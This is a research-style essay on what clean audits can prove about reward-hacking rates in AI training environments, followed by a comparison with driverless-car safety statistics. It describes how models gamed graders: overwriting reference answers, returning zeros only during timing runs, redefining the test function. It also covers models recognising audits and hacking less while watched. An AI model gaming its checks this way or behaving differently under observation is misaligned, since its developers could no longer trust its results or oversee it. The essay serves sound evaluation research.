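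*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore treats the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or seed and no memory of the first campaign. Counting each attempt as a trial would multiply the sample size by the number of attempts in the campaign. According to the paper, this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse its formulas in their own favour.

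If the developer in the example had run one adaptive campaign of ten attempts in each environment, the audit would contain 200 trials. The 1.5% bound on the share of environments that such a campaign can hack would still hold, but the 0.15% bound would be meaningless. If the attackers had also passed notes from one environment to the next, as in the KernelBench runs, all 200 campaigns could fail because of the same misconception. Strictly, the audit would then be a single campaign against the pool, and the exact formula for one clean trial gives an upper bound of 95% on its chance of success.

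One trial can still be strong evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results when the worrying rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%. The campaign's result is strong evidence because of the gap between its two success rates, which the developer has to measure, and the number of attempts inside the campaign doesn't make it stronger.

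### Zeros that come from stopping and repair

Many developers repair an environment as soon as they find an exploit, then attack it again. The automated loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* runs for up to 15 rounds, with up to three attack attempts in each. After the loop has accepted at least one repair, it normally stops when no attack in a round earns the reward, and it labels the environment "robust". A loop that stops this way never has hacks in its last round, because that is the condition for stopping.

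Such a zero can occur even if the repairs do nothing. Suppose that every repair is useless and the attacker always has a 50% chance of success per attempt. Three attempts planned in advance would all fail 12.5% of the time. After the first repair, however, the loop can run up to 14 more rounds, and the chance that all three attempts fail in at least one of them is 1 − 0.875^14, or 85%. The repairs in the paper were far from useless, but the final zero alone could not have shown that. The paper's evidence comes from a separate evaluation of the repaired tasks, in which fresh agents with no record of the loop still hacked some of them.

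The assumption that a repair can only make an environment safer does not justify counting episodes from before the last repair, as one KernelBench task shows. The task asked for a faster way to average the rows of a large table of numbers. The first attack overwrote the stored correct answers with zeros. After a repair, the second read the stored answers and submitted them, and the third altered the reference program. The fourth computed properly during the correctness checks and returned zeros during the timing. The fifth computed the answer once and reused it. After the fifth repair, three attempts failed and the loop stopped.

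While the first exploit was open, the attacker had little reason to look for the fifth, so attempts from that period are weak evidence about the exploits that remained. A repair can also add an exploit. In a task based on the astronomy library Astropy, the repairing model wrote a new function for comparing results, and the next attack overwrote it. The safest rule is to count only episodes that ran on the current version of an environment. For the averaging task, that leaves three clean attempts and an upper bound of 63%.

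A developer who isn't sure a repair worked can instead keep the earlier episodes and count the hack. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a study of safety-critical software, found that one additional failure greatly increases the number of test runs needed for the same confidence. With independent episodes, a bound of 0.15% requires about 2,000 episodes if no hack is observed and about 3,200 if one is.

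Repairing the sampled environments also doesn't fix the rest of the pool. Suppose the audit finds hacks in six of the 200 environments, and the developer repairs those six and reruns them without a hack. The final table shows 200 clean environments, but the thousands that nobody sampled still contain their exploits. The upper bound for those environments is still 5.8%, based on six hackable environments out of 200, and it would be wrong to report 1.5%, based on zero out of 200. If the developer extends the repairs to the whole pool, for example by fixing a shared harness, a new random sample can show whether they worked.

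Even new samples are less informative if the developer keeps drawing them until one is clean. At a true rate of 0.1%, a developer whose repairs did nothing would need about seven audits of 2,000 independent episodes on average to get a clean one, and would then report an upper bound of 0.15%. Fixing the maximum number of audits in advance solves this. With three planned audits, the developer can divide the 5% risk of error equally among them and calculate each bound at 98.3% confidence. The constant in the rule of three then rises to 4.1, and a clean result in any of the three audits gives a bound of 0.20% for 2,000 independent episodes.

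## Judging how hard the probing policy searched

The bounds so far apply only to the policy the auditor ran. If a cautious model produces 2,000 independent clean episodes, its hack rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, but another model might hack half the time in the same environments. Because training changes the model, a developer who wants to bound hacks during training has to assume something about how the changed model relates to the starting one.

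*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that finding no harmful answers in a test puts no limit on the rate of harmful answers in deployment, because all the harm could come from requests that are rare in the test and common among users. The same argument applies to policies, since a policy determines which kinds of episode occur. For example, the trained policy may edit the test files in every episode even if the probing policy almost never touches them.

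The simplest link is a ratio. Let R be the trained policy's hack rate divided by the probing policy's. The upper bound for the trained policy is then R times the probing policy's bound:

p ≈ R × 3/n

For 2,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.15% if R is 1, 1.5% if R is 10 and 15% if R is 100. Once R exceeds n/3, here 667, the formula gives a bound above 100%, which doesn't rule out any exploit rate. A developer who doesn't know R therefore has no bound on the trained policy. The developer can't get R from the audit, and R is infinite if the trained policy uses an exploit that the probing policy never uses.

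Importance sampling predicts one policy's results from another policy's episodes by giving more weight to episodes that the policy being assessed would be more likely to produce. If the audit found no exploits, the predicted exploit rate is always zero, because every weight multiplies a count of zero. The method also becomes unreliable when the policies differ too much. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tried to assess several policies from 2,000 logged word games played by an honest policy. For a policy with slightly different training settings, the effective sample size was 64% of the number of logged games. For each of three policies that exploited a flaw in the scoring, it rounded to 0%.

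EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to get around this by producing hacks on purpose. The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits, started the original model off with the copy's reasoning, and corrected for how unlikely the original was to reason that way. Early in training, their estimates of the hack rate were still too low by orders of magnitude.

### The same tasks under different attackers

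A developer could try to measure R by running a weak and a strong attacker in the same environments. Rajan made such a comparison on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks in a June 2026 paper, revised in November. His attacker saw the tests and part of the correct fix, and wrote up to three patches per task. A task counted as hackable only if a passing patch behaved differently from the correct fix.

Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs, an average of 57.8%. It hacked 35 different tasks across the three runs, so in each run it missed six or seven tasks that it hacked in another.

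Some of these patches differ from the correct fix only on inputs the bug report never mentions, and a few may be legitimate alternatives. A stricter count that includes only differences on inputs the report describes gives rates of 8.2% and 21.8%. The ratio between the models is about 2.6 or 2.7 either way.

The attacker's information also matters. When Rajan withheld the correct fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. In 28 of the 91 patches that passed the tests, the model had written the correct fix even though the prompt told it to cheat. An auditor who asks for hacks can therefore get honest solutions, which the final count does not distinguish from failed searches.

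*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* compares attackers with and without access to the verifier's code on 102 repaired Terminal Bench tasks. In three attempts per task, attackers with no hints hacked 13% to 18% of the tasks, depending on the model, and attackers with the code hacked 59% to 72%. Attackers given a list of publicly documented exploits instead of the code did worse than those with no hints. Claude Opus 5 hacked 6.9% of the tasks with the list and 17.6% without it. The list dated from before the repairs, so it probably led the model to spend its attempts on exploits that no longer worked.

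An instruction to hack can raise one model's exploit rate much more than another's. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. The two models differ mainly in what they do without being asked, which an auditor who never asked for hacks would mistake for a large difference in what they can exploit.

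| Tasks | Weaker search | Stronger search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 4: 22.4% | Sonnet 5.5: 57.8% | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5.5 | without the fix: 32.0% | with part of the fix: 57.8% | 1.8 |
| Repaired Terminal Bench, Opus 5 | unhinted: 17.6% | verifier-aware: 71.6% | 4.1 |
| Repaired Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | unhinted: 12.7% | verifier-aware: 61.8% | 4.9 |
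| Repaired KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | unhinted: 1.9% | verifier-aware: 75.5% | 40 |
| Repaired KernelBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | unhinted: 0% | verifier-aware: 90.6% | none |
| New kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS 20B | unprompted: about 25% | prompted: about 35% | 1.4 |
| New kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B | unprompted: under 5% | prompted: about 35% | over 7 |

*Results from Rajan, Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments and EleutherAI. The ratios are calculated from the two columns before them.*

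The ratios run from 1.4 to 40. One row has no ratio because the unhinted attacker found no hacks, and a developer with a clean audit is in the same position. Suppose the developer had used GPT-5.6 Sol's ratio of 4.9 from Terminal Bench to interpret that model's zero on KernelBench. The upper bound for the unhinted attacker was 5.5% of tasks, so the linked bound would have been 27%. With access to the code, the same model hacked 90.6% of tasks.

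### Discrimination and positive controls

A more direct approach is to ask how often the search would have succeeded if there had been something to find. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* builds its measure of a testing procedure from two probabilities. The first, q1, is the chance that one trial of the procedure succeeds if the worrying hypothesis is true, and q0 is that chance if the acceptable hypothesis is true. A clean trial multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). The paper expresses this as a number of bits, which it calls the per-trial discrimination:

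κ = |log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|

One bit halves the odds. The failed campaign in the previous section, with q1 at 90% and q0 at 10%, provides 3.17 bits. If q0 were 85%, five failed campaigns together would provide only 2.92 bits. If q1 and q0 were both 90%, the discrimination would be zero, and a failure would give no information, however impressive the attacker's record.

The worrying hypothesis might be that an environment has an exploit, and the acceptable one that it has none. Then q0 is zero as long as reviewers clear every false alarm, because there is no exploit to find. How much a failed search lowers the odds of an exploit therefore depends only on q1. The odds fall by 90% if the attacker finds an exploit in 90% of exploitable environments, but by only 10% if it finds one in 10% of them.

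Measuring q1 requires a positive control, a case where the auditor already knows that what the test looks for is present. For a test of models, this is a reference model with the dangerous capability. According to the paper, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. For an audit of environments, the auditor runs the probing policy in environments with known exploits, using the same prompt, tools and number of attempts as in the audit. If the policy hacks none of them, perhaps because the model refuses to cheat, a clean audit by that policy is no evidence that exploits are rare.

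The unrepaired Terminal Bench tasks are a good control because every one has an exploit, as verifier-aware Opus 5 showed by hacking all 102. Without hints, Opus 5 hacked 87.3% of them within three attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37.3%. On similar tasks, three attempts by Opus 5 without a hack would cut the odds that a task has an exploit to about an eighth, while three by Gemini would cut them by just over a third.

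These figures would badly mislead anyone who applied them to the *repaired* tasks. After the repairs, verifier-aware Opus 5 could still hack 73 of the 102 tasks, but unhinted Opus 5 hacked only 18, so its q1 on exploitable tasks fell from 87% to at most 25%. The drop was even larger on KernelBench. Without hints, GPT-5.6 Sol went from a perfect score on the control, hacking all 53 tasks before the repairs, to hacking none afterwards, although at least 48 still had an exploit that it could use if it saw the code.

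Repairs remove the exploits that are easiest to find, so a control made of easy exploits overstates the same attacker's ability to find those that remain. The 48 repaired KernelBench tasks would make a better control for the next audit, because their exploits remained after one round of search. Even then, the auditor has to assume that the unknown exploits in the pool are about as hard to find as the known ones in the control.

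### A red team that hacked nothing

Rajan also reports an audit of Terminal-Bench-Science that found no hacks, and a different kind of test on some of the same tasks. In each task, a model produces a scientific result, such as fitted parameters or a reconstructed map, and a grader compares it with what a correct analysis would give. The attacker was Sonnet 5.5 working as an agent, with an hour and one attempt per task. It was told to work out how the grader behaved, build an imitation of it and try at least three families of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading.

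It scored zero on all 61 tasks that finished. If these were a random sample from a large pool, the exact formula would give an upper bound of 4.8% on the share of tasks such an attacker can hack in one attempt.

Rajan then tested the graders without an attacker. For 40 tasks, a program damaged the reference solution's output by rescaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting the file short or replacing values with "not a number". It ran all 780 damaged outputs through the real graders. For 35 tasks, the grader accepted nothing that was clearly wrong. The other five graders accepted some clearly wrong outputs. One accepted a map of magnetic susceptibility with every value 34% too high. Another checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so an output that gave no location for any optimum earned full reward.

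The red team had finished four of those five tasks and hacked none of them. Four out of 61 is 6.6%, which is more than the upper bound of 4.8%. Both figures can be right because the bound is for tasks that this attacker can hack in an hour, and the 6.6% is for tasks whose graders accept a wrong answer. The bound would be wrong if read as a limit on the share of tasks with faulty graders.

It is less clear how much these faults matter for training. A model that can produce a map with every value 34% too high has already done most of the analysis, so the loose tolerance saves it little effort. The missing locations are a better shortcut, because a model could skip part of the analysis without penalty. In both cases, training would reward a wrong answer as much as a right one. Altering reference outputs can reveal that a grader ignores a column, but not that a model could recover the hidden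 answer from elsewhere in its workspace.

On two other benchmarks in Rajan's study, the upper bound from a blind attacker that found no hacks was still above the observed hack rate of an informed one. Sonnet 5.5 made a single blind attempt at each of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a newer release of the command-line benchmark, and hacked none, for an upper bound of 4.7%. When it could read the tests, it hacked two, or 3.2%. On 67 science tasks, blind attempts again produced no hacks and informed ones produced one, in which the model regenerated the grader's hidden text from a fixed random seed. A developer could not have known that these bounds would hold without running the informed attack.

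### How training changes the policy

Even a perfect measurement of the starting model applies only to that model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the sibling models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks and found substantially more hacking in R1-Zero, which had gone through more reinforcement learning.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) followed the change within single training runs. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that it could exploit by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests. Nothing in the prompt suggested this, and nobody had trained the model to do it. In all ten unmonitored runs on hard problems, hacks eventually outnumbered correct solutions.

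In earlier runs with the same exploit, the model discovered it after about 80 to 100 training steps. The model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of episodes before training and in about 93% afterwards, roughly a thousand times as often. An audit of 2,000 independent episodes before training would have found no hacks or attempts about one time in six. Multiplying the resulting upper bound of 0.15% by the true R would have given 155%, which is above 100% and so doesn't limit the exploit rate.

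Low starting rates sometimes keep an exploit from taking hold. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language model as the verifier. Such verifiers accept some empty answers, for example a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, the researchers measured how often the starting model produced it and how often the verifier accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of episodes in a training step to get the expected number of hacks of that kind per step, which they call exposure.

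The untouched model almost never gave empty answers, so the researchers taught it to give them by mixing some into its earlier training data. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of a main run. At 256 episodes per step, an exposure of 1.92 corresponds to a hack rate of 0.75%.

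A clean audit of 2,000 episodes excludes a rate of 1.92 hacks per step of 256 episodes, because at the upper bound of 0.15% a step would contain only 0.38 on average. But the exploits that took hold were rewarded between 234 and 804 times first, and the speed at which those rewards accumulated seemed to be what mattered. At the same 0.15% rate, Xiaomi's batches of 25,000 episodes would contain 38 hacks each and reach 234 in about six batches. Nobody has shown that the figures from a small model carry over to a run of that size. If they do, a hack rate that is harmless in a small experiment could be high enough for an exploit to take hold in a large one.

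Exposure before training also predicts only which exploit comes first. In four of the later runs, Lyu and colleagues taught the model two exploits, one of which the verifier accepted more readily than the other. In three of these runs, the exploit with the lower exposure took hold 10 to 130 steps after the first one and had replaced it by step 300. Its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, lower than that of any exploit that took hold in the main runs. An auditor who dismissed it as too rare would have missed the exploit that the final model used.

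The training settings matter too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when hacks first made up half of all episodes. Models with a higher initial hack rate did not always reach that point sooner. More attempts per task made it come earlier, as did ordering tasks from easy to hard. This fits with the findings of Lyu and colleagues, who kept the number of attempts and the learning rate fixed while varying the exposure.

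Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns how hacking spreads from task to task, using a few runs that need little compute. For eight new training plans, its prediction of the median takeover step was off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the same plan. But the simulator takes the logarithm of each task's starting hack rate, which is undefined at zero, so it replaces a zero with a small positive number. After an audit that finds no hacks, the forecast would depend partly on that number, much as a Bayesian bound depends on the prior.

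An audit of hack rates also leaves out problem difficulty. When Wong and colleagues mixed in easier problems, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, exploits took hold only on hard problems. Training reinforces a hack most strongly when little else in its group earns a reward, as in the example of one trick among 15 honest failures.

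### Exploits that training did not find

Some training runs leave an open exploit unused. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven runs meant to make a very small model exploit a flawed reward. The reward gave points for Wordle's coloured clues, so a player could collect more by dragging a game out than by solving it.

In the first runs, stalling scored almost no higher than honest play, and the model mostly became a better player. The author then changed the reward so that stalling earned about 3.3 points per game and quick solving earned about 2. During the sixth run, the average game grew to six turns, as the author had hoped, but by the end it had fallen back to fewer than four. The seventh run removed a penalty that had kept the model close to its starting point, but no lasting hack appeared.

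The reward could still be exploited. The author later trained the same model to imitate a program that exploited it, and the model learned to do so. One model trained this way solved more games than the original but scored worse on a measure that took speed into account. If the seven failed runs had been independent repeats of one experiment, the exact formula would give an upper bound of 35% on the chance that such a run produces a lasting hack. But the author changed the reward or the penalty each time, so even this weak bound does not strictly apply.

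EleutherAI similarly found that larger Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack very slowly, if at all, across many variations of RL unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Models from the same family hacked in every run on hard problems in the study by Wong and colleagues, so the model family alone doesn't explain whether models learn to hack. In that study, redefining one function worked on every problem, while EleutherAI's problems had 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own trick. A trick that works on every problem earns rewards in every batch, which may be why the models learned it so reliably.

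### Models that recognise a test

A model may also hack less in an audit than in training because it suspects a test. In that case, R is above 1 however similar the two policies look. Running more episodes reduces the chance of missing hacks through bad luck, but it does not fix this problem.

Suppose there is a probability w that the model recognises the audit and avoids hacking throughout. The chance of a clean audit at hack rate p is then:

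w + (1 − w)(1 − p)^n

At w = 3%, the upper bound for 2,000 episodes rises from 0.15% to 0.19%. At w = 5% or more, the chance of a clean audit is at least 5% whatever the hack rate, so no number of episodes gives a 95% bound. A million clean episodes could all be due to the model behaving better than usual, just as a hundred attempts in an adaptive campaign can all fail because of one mistake.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested whether more realistic audits bring out more hacking. They used Petri, a tool in which one model sets up a scenario and watches how another behaves. In each scenario, the target model had to fix a bug, faced a test that no honest solution could pass, and was told not to change the tests. To measure realism, they gave a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real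 use, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly chose the audit in 4.6% of comparisons, and in 32.8% when the auditing model could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

The hack rate of the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not change significantly. For the older Sonnet 3.7 it rose slightly, with wide error bars. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. Each condition had 50 audits, so if the model hacked in about half of them, a difference of nearly 20 percentage points might not have been statistically significant. The more realistic audits also still scored well below 50%, the level at which the judge could not have told them from real use. Kissane and colleagues add that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

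An audit of training environments has an advantage over an audit of deployment behavior because the auditor can use the same environments, files and instructions as training. A model that suspects a test in the audit will therefore probably suspect one in training too. The auditor loses this advantage by adding a prompt that asks for hacks. A positive control can reveal whether the model complies with such a prompt, but a model that cheats openly in obvious control environments might still avoid cheating in the real ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that q1 from the control is then too high, and the clean audit is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

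### When an informed search fails

Clean audits can be useful even before anyone has measured R. An auditor can choose a probing policy that should be better at finding exploits than the model in training, in which case R is probably below 1. A verifier-aware attacker, for example, reads code that the trained model normally never sees, is told to cheat, and doesn't have to learn by trial and error that cheating increases reward.

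Access to the verifier's code can make up for a weaker model. In the repair loop of *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna both searched for exploits and repaired them. When Luna could read the verifier's code during its attacks, it found exploits that it otherwise missed. Verifier-aware Opus 5 then succeeded in 63% of its attempts on the repaired Terminal Bench tasks, compared with 91% when Luna had attacked without the code.

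Attackers of this kind can also find far more exploits than ordinary use reveals. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, Rajan's one-shot attacks hacked 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Among 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted to its public leaderboard, his review confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, and some of those may be honest mistakes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first rate counts tasks and the second counts patches, and the leaderboard models were not trained on these tasks. Still, we also can't assume that training will find every exploit that an informed attacker can use. If a verifier-aware attack succeeds on 60% of a pool, the verifiers need work, but that figure is not a forecast of the hack rate in training.

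A failed attack supports a stronger inference. Suppose a verifier-aware attacker searches 200 randomly drawn environments and hacks none, and that it would succeed in at least 80% of the environments the trained policy could ever learn to hack. The upper bound on the share of such environments is then 3/(200 × 0.8), or 1.9%. If training visits all environments equally often, the same bound applies to the hack rate per episode, even if the policy learns to hack all of those environments every time. This bound is over twelve times the 0.15% bound from 2,000 clean episodes by an ordinary policy, but it doesn't depend on R, so it still applies after training has changed the policy.

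The 80% figure is the weak point. A training run makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever works, so it can find exploits that an attacker with a few attempts per environment misses. In every run, Sonnet 5.5 missed six or seven hackable SWE-bench tasks, even when it could see part of the solution. Avalon-M1's developers found leaked answers in 60 environments even after their audit.

The developer can estimate this figure from past training runs. After a run, the developer can list the environments in which the policy learned to hack, restore the versions from before training, and give them to the attacker without saying what the policy did. The share that the attacker hacks estimates q1 for exploits that training does find. If the attacker succeeds in only 8 of 20 such environments, the bound in the example rises from 1.9% to 3.75%. The estimate leaves out hacks that nobody noticed during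 the earlier run. A more capable model may also find exploits that its predecessor did not, so the developer has to repeat the exercise with each new generation of models.

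## What failure-free driving can prove, and how far the comparison carries

Engineers who build driverless cars also have to show that an event is rare when their tests rarely or never produce it. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The distances were too long to cover before the cars went on sale. In the journal version, published that December, they concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Driverless cars have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, so their record now shows which questions a long test can settle.

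### 275 million miles without a death

Let R be the probability that a car drives one mile without a failure. If it drives n miles without one, the confidence C that its reliability is at least R is 1 − R^n. Solving for n gives the RAND formula:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R, the probability of driving a mile without a death, is 1 − 0.0000000109. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are at least this reliable, they would have to drive n = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

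This is the rule of three with miles in place of episodes: dividing 3 by 0.0000000109 gives the same 275 million.

Testing for more frequent events takes far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Showing that the same fleet matches that rate would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving.

Kalra and Paddock call the failure-free distance a lower bound, since real cars will sometimes fail. They also calculated the distances for tests that allow deaths:

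| What the test should establish about deaths, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no deaths in the test) | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with a 50% chance of detecting this | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The same, with an 80% chance | 11 billion | 518 years |
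| The rate is 5% lower, with an 80% chance | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

The failure-free test requires the fewest miles, but many good cars would fail it. A car 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 9% chance of passing.

Like a failure-free driving test, an audit that allows no hacks can easily fail even when the true hack rate is below the limit. Suppose a developer plans 3,000 independent episodes to show that the hack rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the audit has only a 22% chance of finding no hacks. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs environments with a hack rate several times lower than the limit, or a longer audit that tolerates a few hacks.

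### Evidence from before the road test

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) objected that the RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before road testing begins. For example, a car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify that system by conventional means. One of the coauthors was Strigini, whose work on faultless software is discussed earlier.

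An ordinary Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge only if the assessor specifies a complete prior distribution. The team's method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only the assessor's probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some very low goal, ε. Many priors are consistent with that probability, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

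Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method and proved which prior that is. Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε. After a clean test, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and all the rest just above p. Any belief between ε and p would support the claim. Belief far above p would do little damage, because a clean test nearly rules out high rates. Just above p, the claim is false but a clean test is still fairly likely. The lowest possible confidence is then:

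θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Take a developer who is 50% confident that the hack rate is close to zero and wants to claim that it is at most 0.1%. The worst case puts the other 50% just above 0.1%. At a near-zero rate, 2,000 clean episodes are almost certain. At 0.1%, they have a probability of 13.5%. The confidence in the claim is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 88%

Earlier, 88% was the probability that a pool has no exploit, assuming that any exploit would produce one hack in 1,000 episodes. Here the developer assumes nothing about how the other half of the belief is spread, and the figure is at least 88% however that half is spread.

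For cars, the number of miles needed depends on how confident the engineers were beforehand. If they were 90% confident that their cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to claim with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If they were 10% confident, they would need 476 million. If they were 50% confident, they would need 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

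### Why strong claims still rest on the prior

The next table applies the formula to 2,000 clean episodes, for developers who start with different levels of confidence that the rate is near zero.

| Claim about the hack rate | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| At most 0.1% | 45% | 88% | 98.5% |
| At most 0.01% | 12% | 55% | 92% |
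| At most 0.001% | 10.2% | 50.5% | 90.2% |

After the audit, all three developers have the same confidence in the 1% claim, but each one's confidence in the 0.001% claim is almost unchanged. A developer who starts with 95% confidence could make any of these claims at the 95% level without running an audit. That confidence would come entirely from the engineering arguments, so a reader would need to check those arguments rather than the episodes.

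Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of failure-free testing supports a bound below the goal ε, because the true rate could be exactly ε. If a developer's engineering evidence concerns a rate of one in 100,000, a longer audit cannot support a claim of one in a million.

Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the driving required. In one of the paper's examples, engineers with 90% prior confidence want to show a death rate of at most 0.412 per 100 million miles. The formula requires 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.88 billion if there is one. With a uniform prior, the requirement after one death would be 1.15 billion. The increase is so large because, after a death, the worst-case prior puts the engineers' 90% at the lowest rate they consider possible, one death in a million billion miles. A death is nearly impossible at that rate, so observing one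 discredits the engineers' prior belief.

### What driverless cars have done since

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a difference of 841 crashes. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a difference of 55. The headline of Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, refers to 841 injuries avoided, but 841 is the number of crashes, and one crash can injure several people.

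Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts its human benchmark by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, where underreporting is probably smaller. It also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). It covered about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, and found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries for Waymo. The reduction in crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that result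 is based on two crashes.

Teoh and colleagues also had to decide what to count as a crash. Companies had to report incidents as small as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, 159 met or possibly met this test. A looser or stricter reading would have changed Waymo's crash rate, much as the rule for confirming a hack changes the result of an audit.

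These results support the RAND report's more hopeful finding, that a few million miles could show whether the cars injure fewer people. The results apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for the other companies.

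### What the record says about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of being in none. The rule of three gives an upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate of 6 per 100 million miles, 2.7 times the human rate. The clean record therefore does not show that the cars were less deadly than human drivers.

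Waymo's driverless cars were later involved in fatal crashes. *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car, in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. An SUV drove at high speed into a line of cars at a red light, which included an empty Waymo, and killed one person. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, from the same newsletter, reports a second fatal crash, in Tempe, Arizona, in late summer 2025. A motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo, another car then hit the motorcycle, and the rider died.

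Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death through June 2026, and the two fatal ones are probably among them. The true number could be higher, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo. That crash is not in Waymo's figures, which end in June and cover five other cities.

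At the human rate from the IIHS study, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles. The chance of two or fewer would then be 6%, and the chance of three or fewer would be 15%. The record suggests fewer deaths than with human drivers, but it falls short of 95% confidence even if the true count is two. This calculation is rough because the IIHS rate comes from earlier years and covers only four of the five cities.

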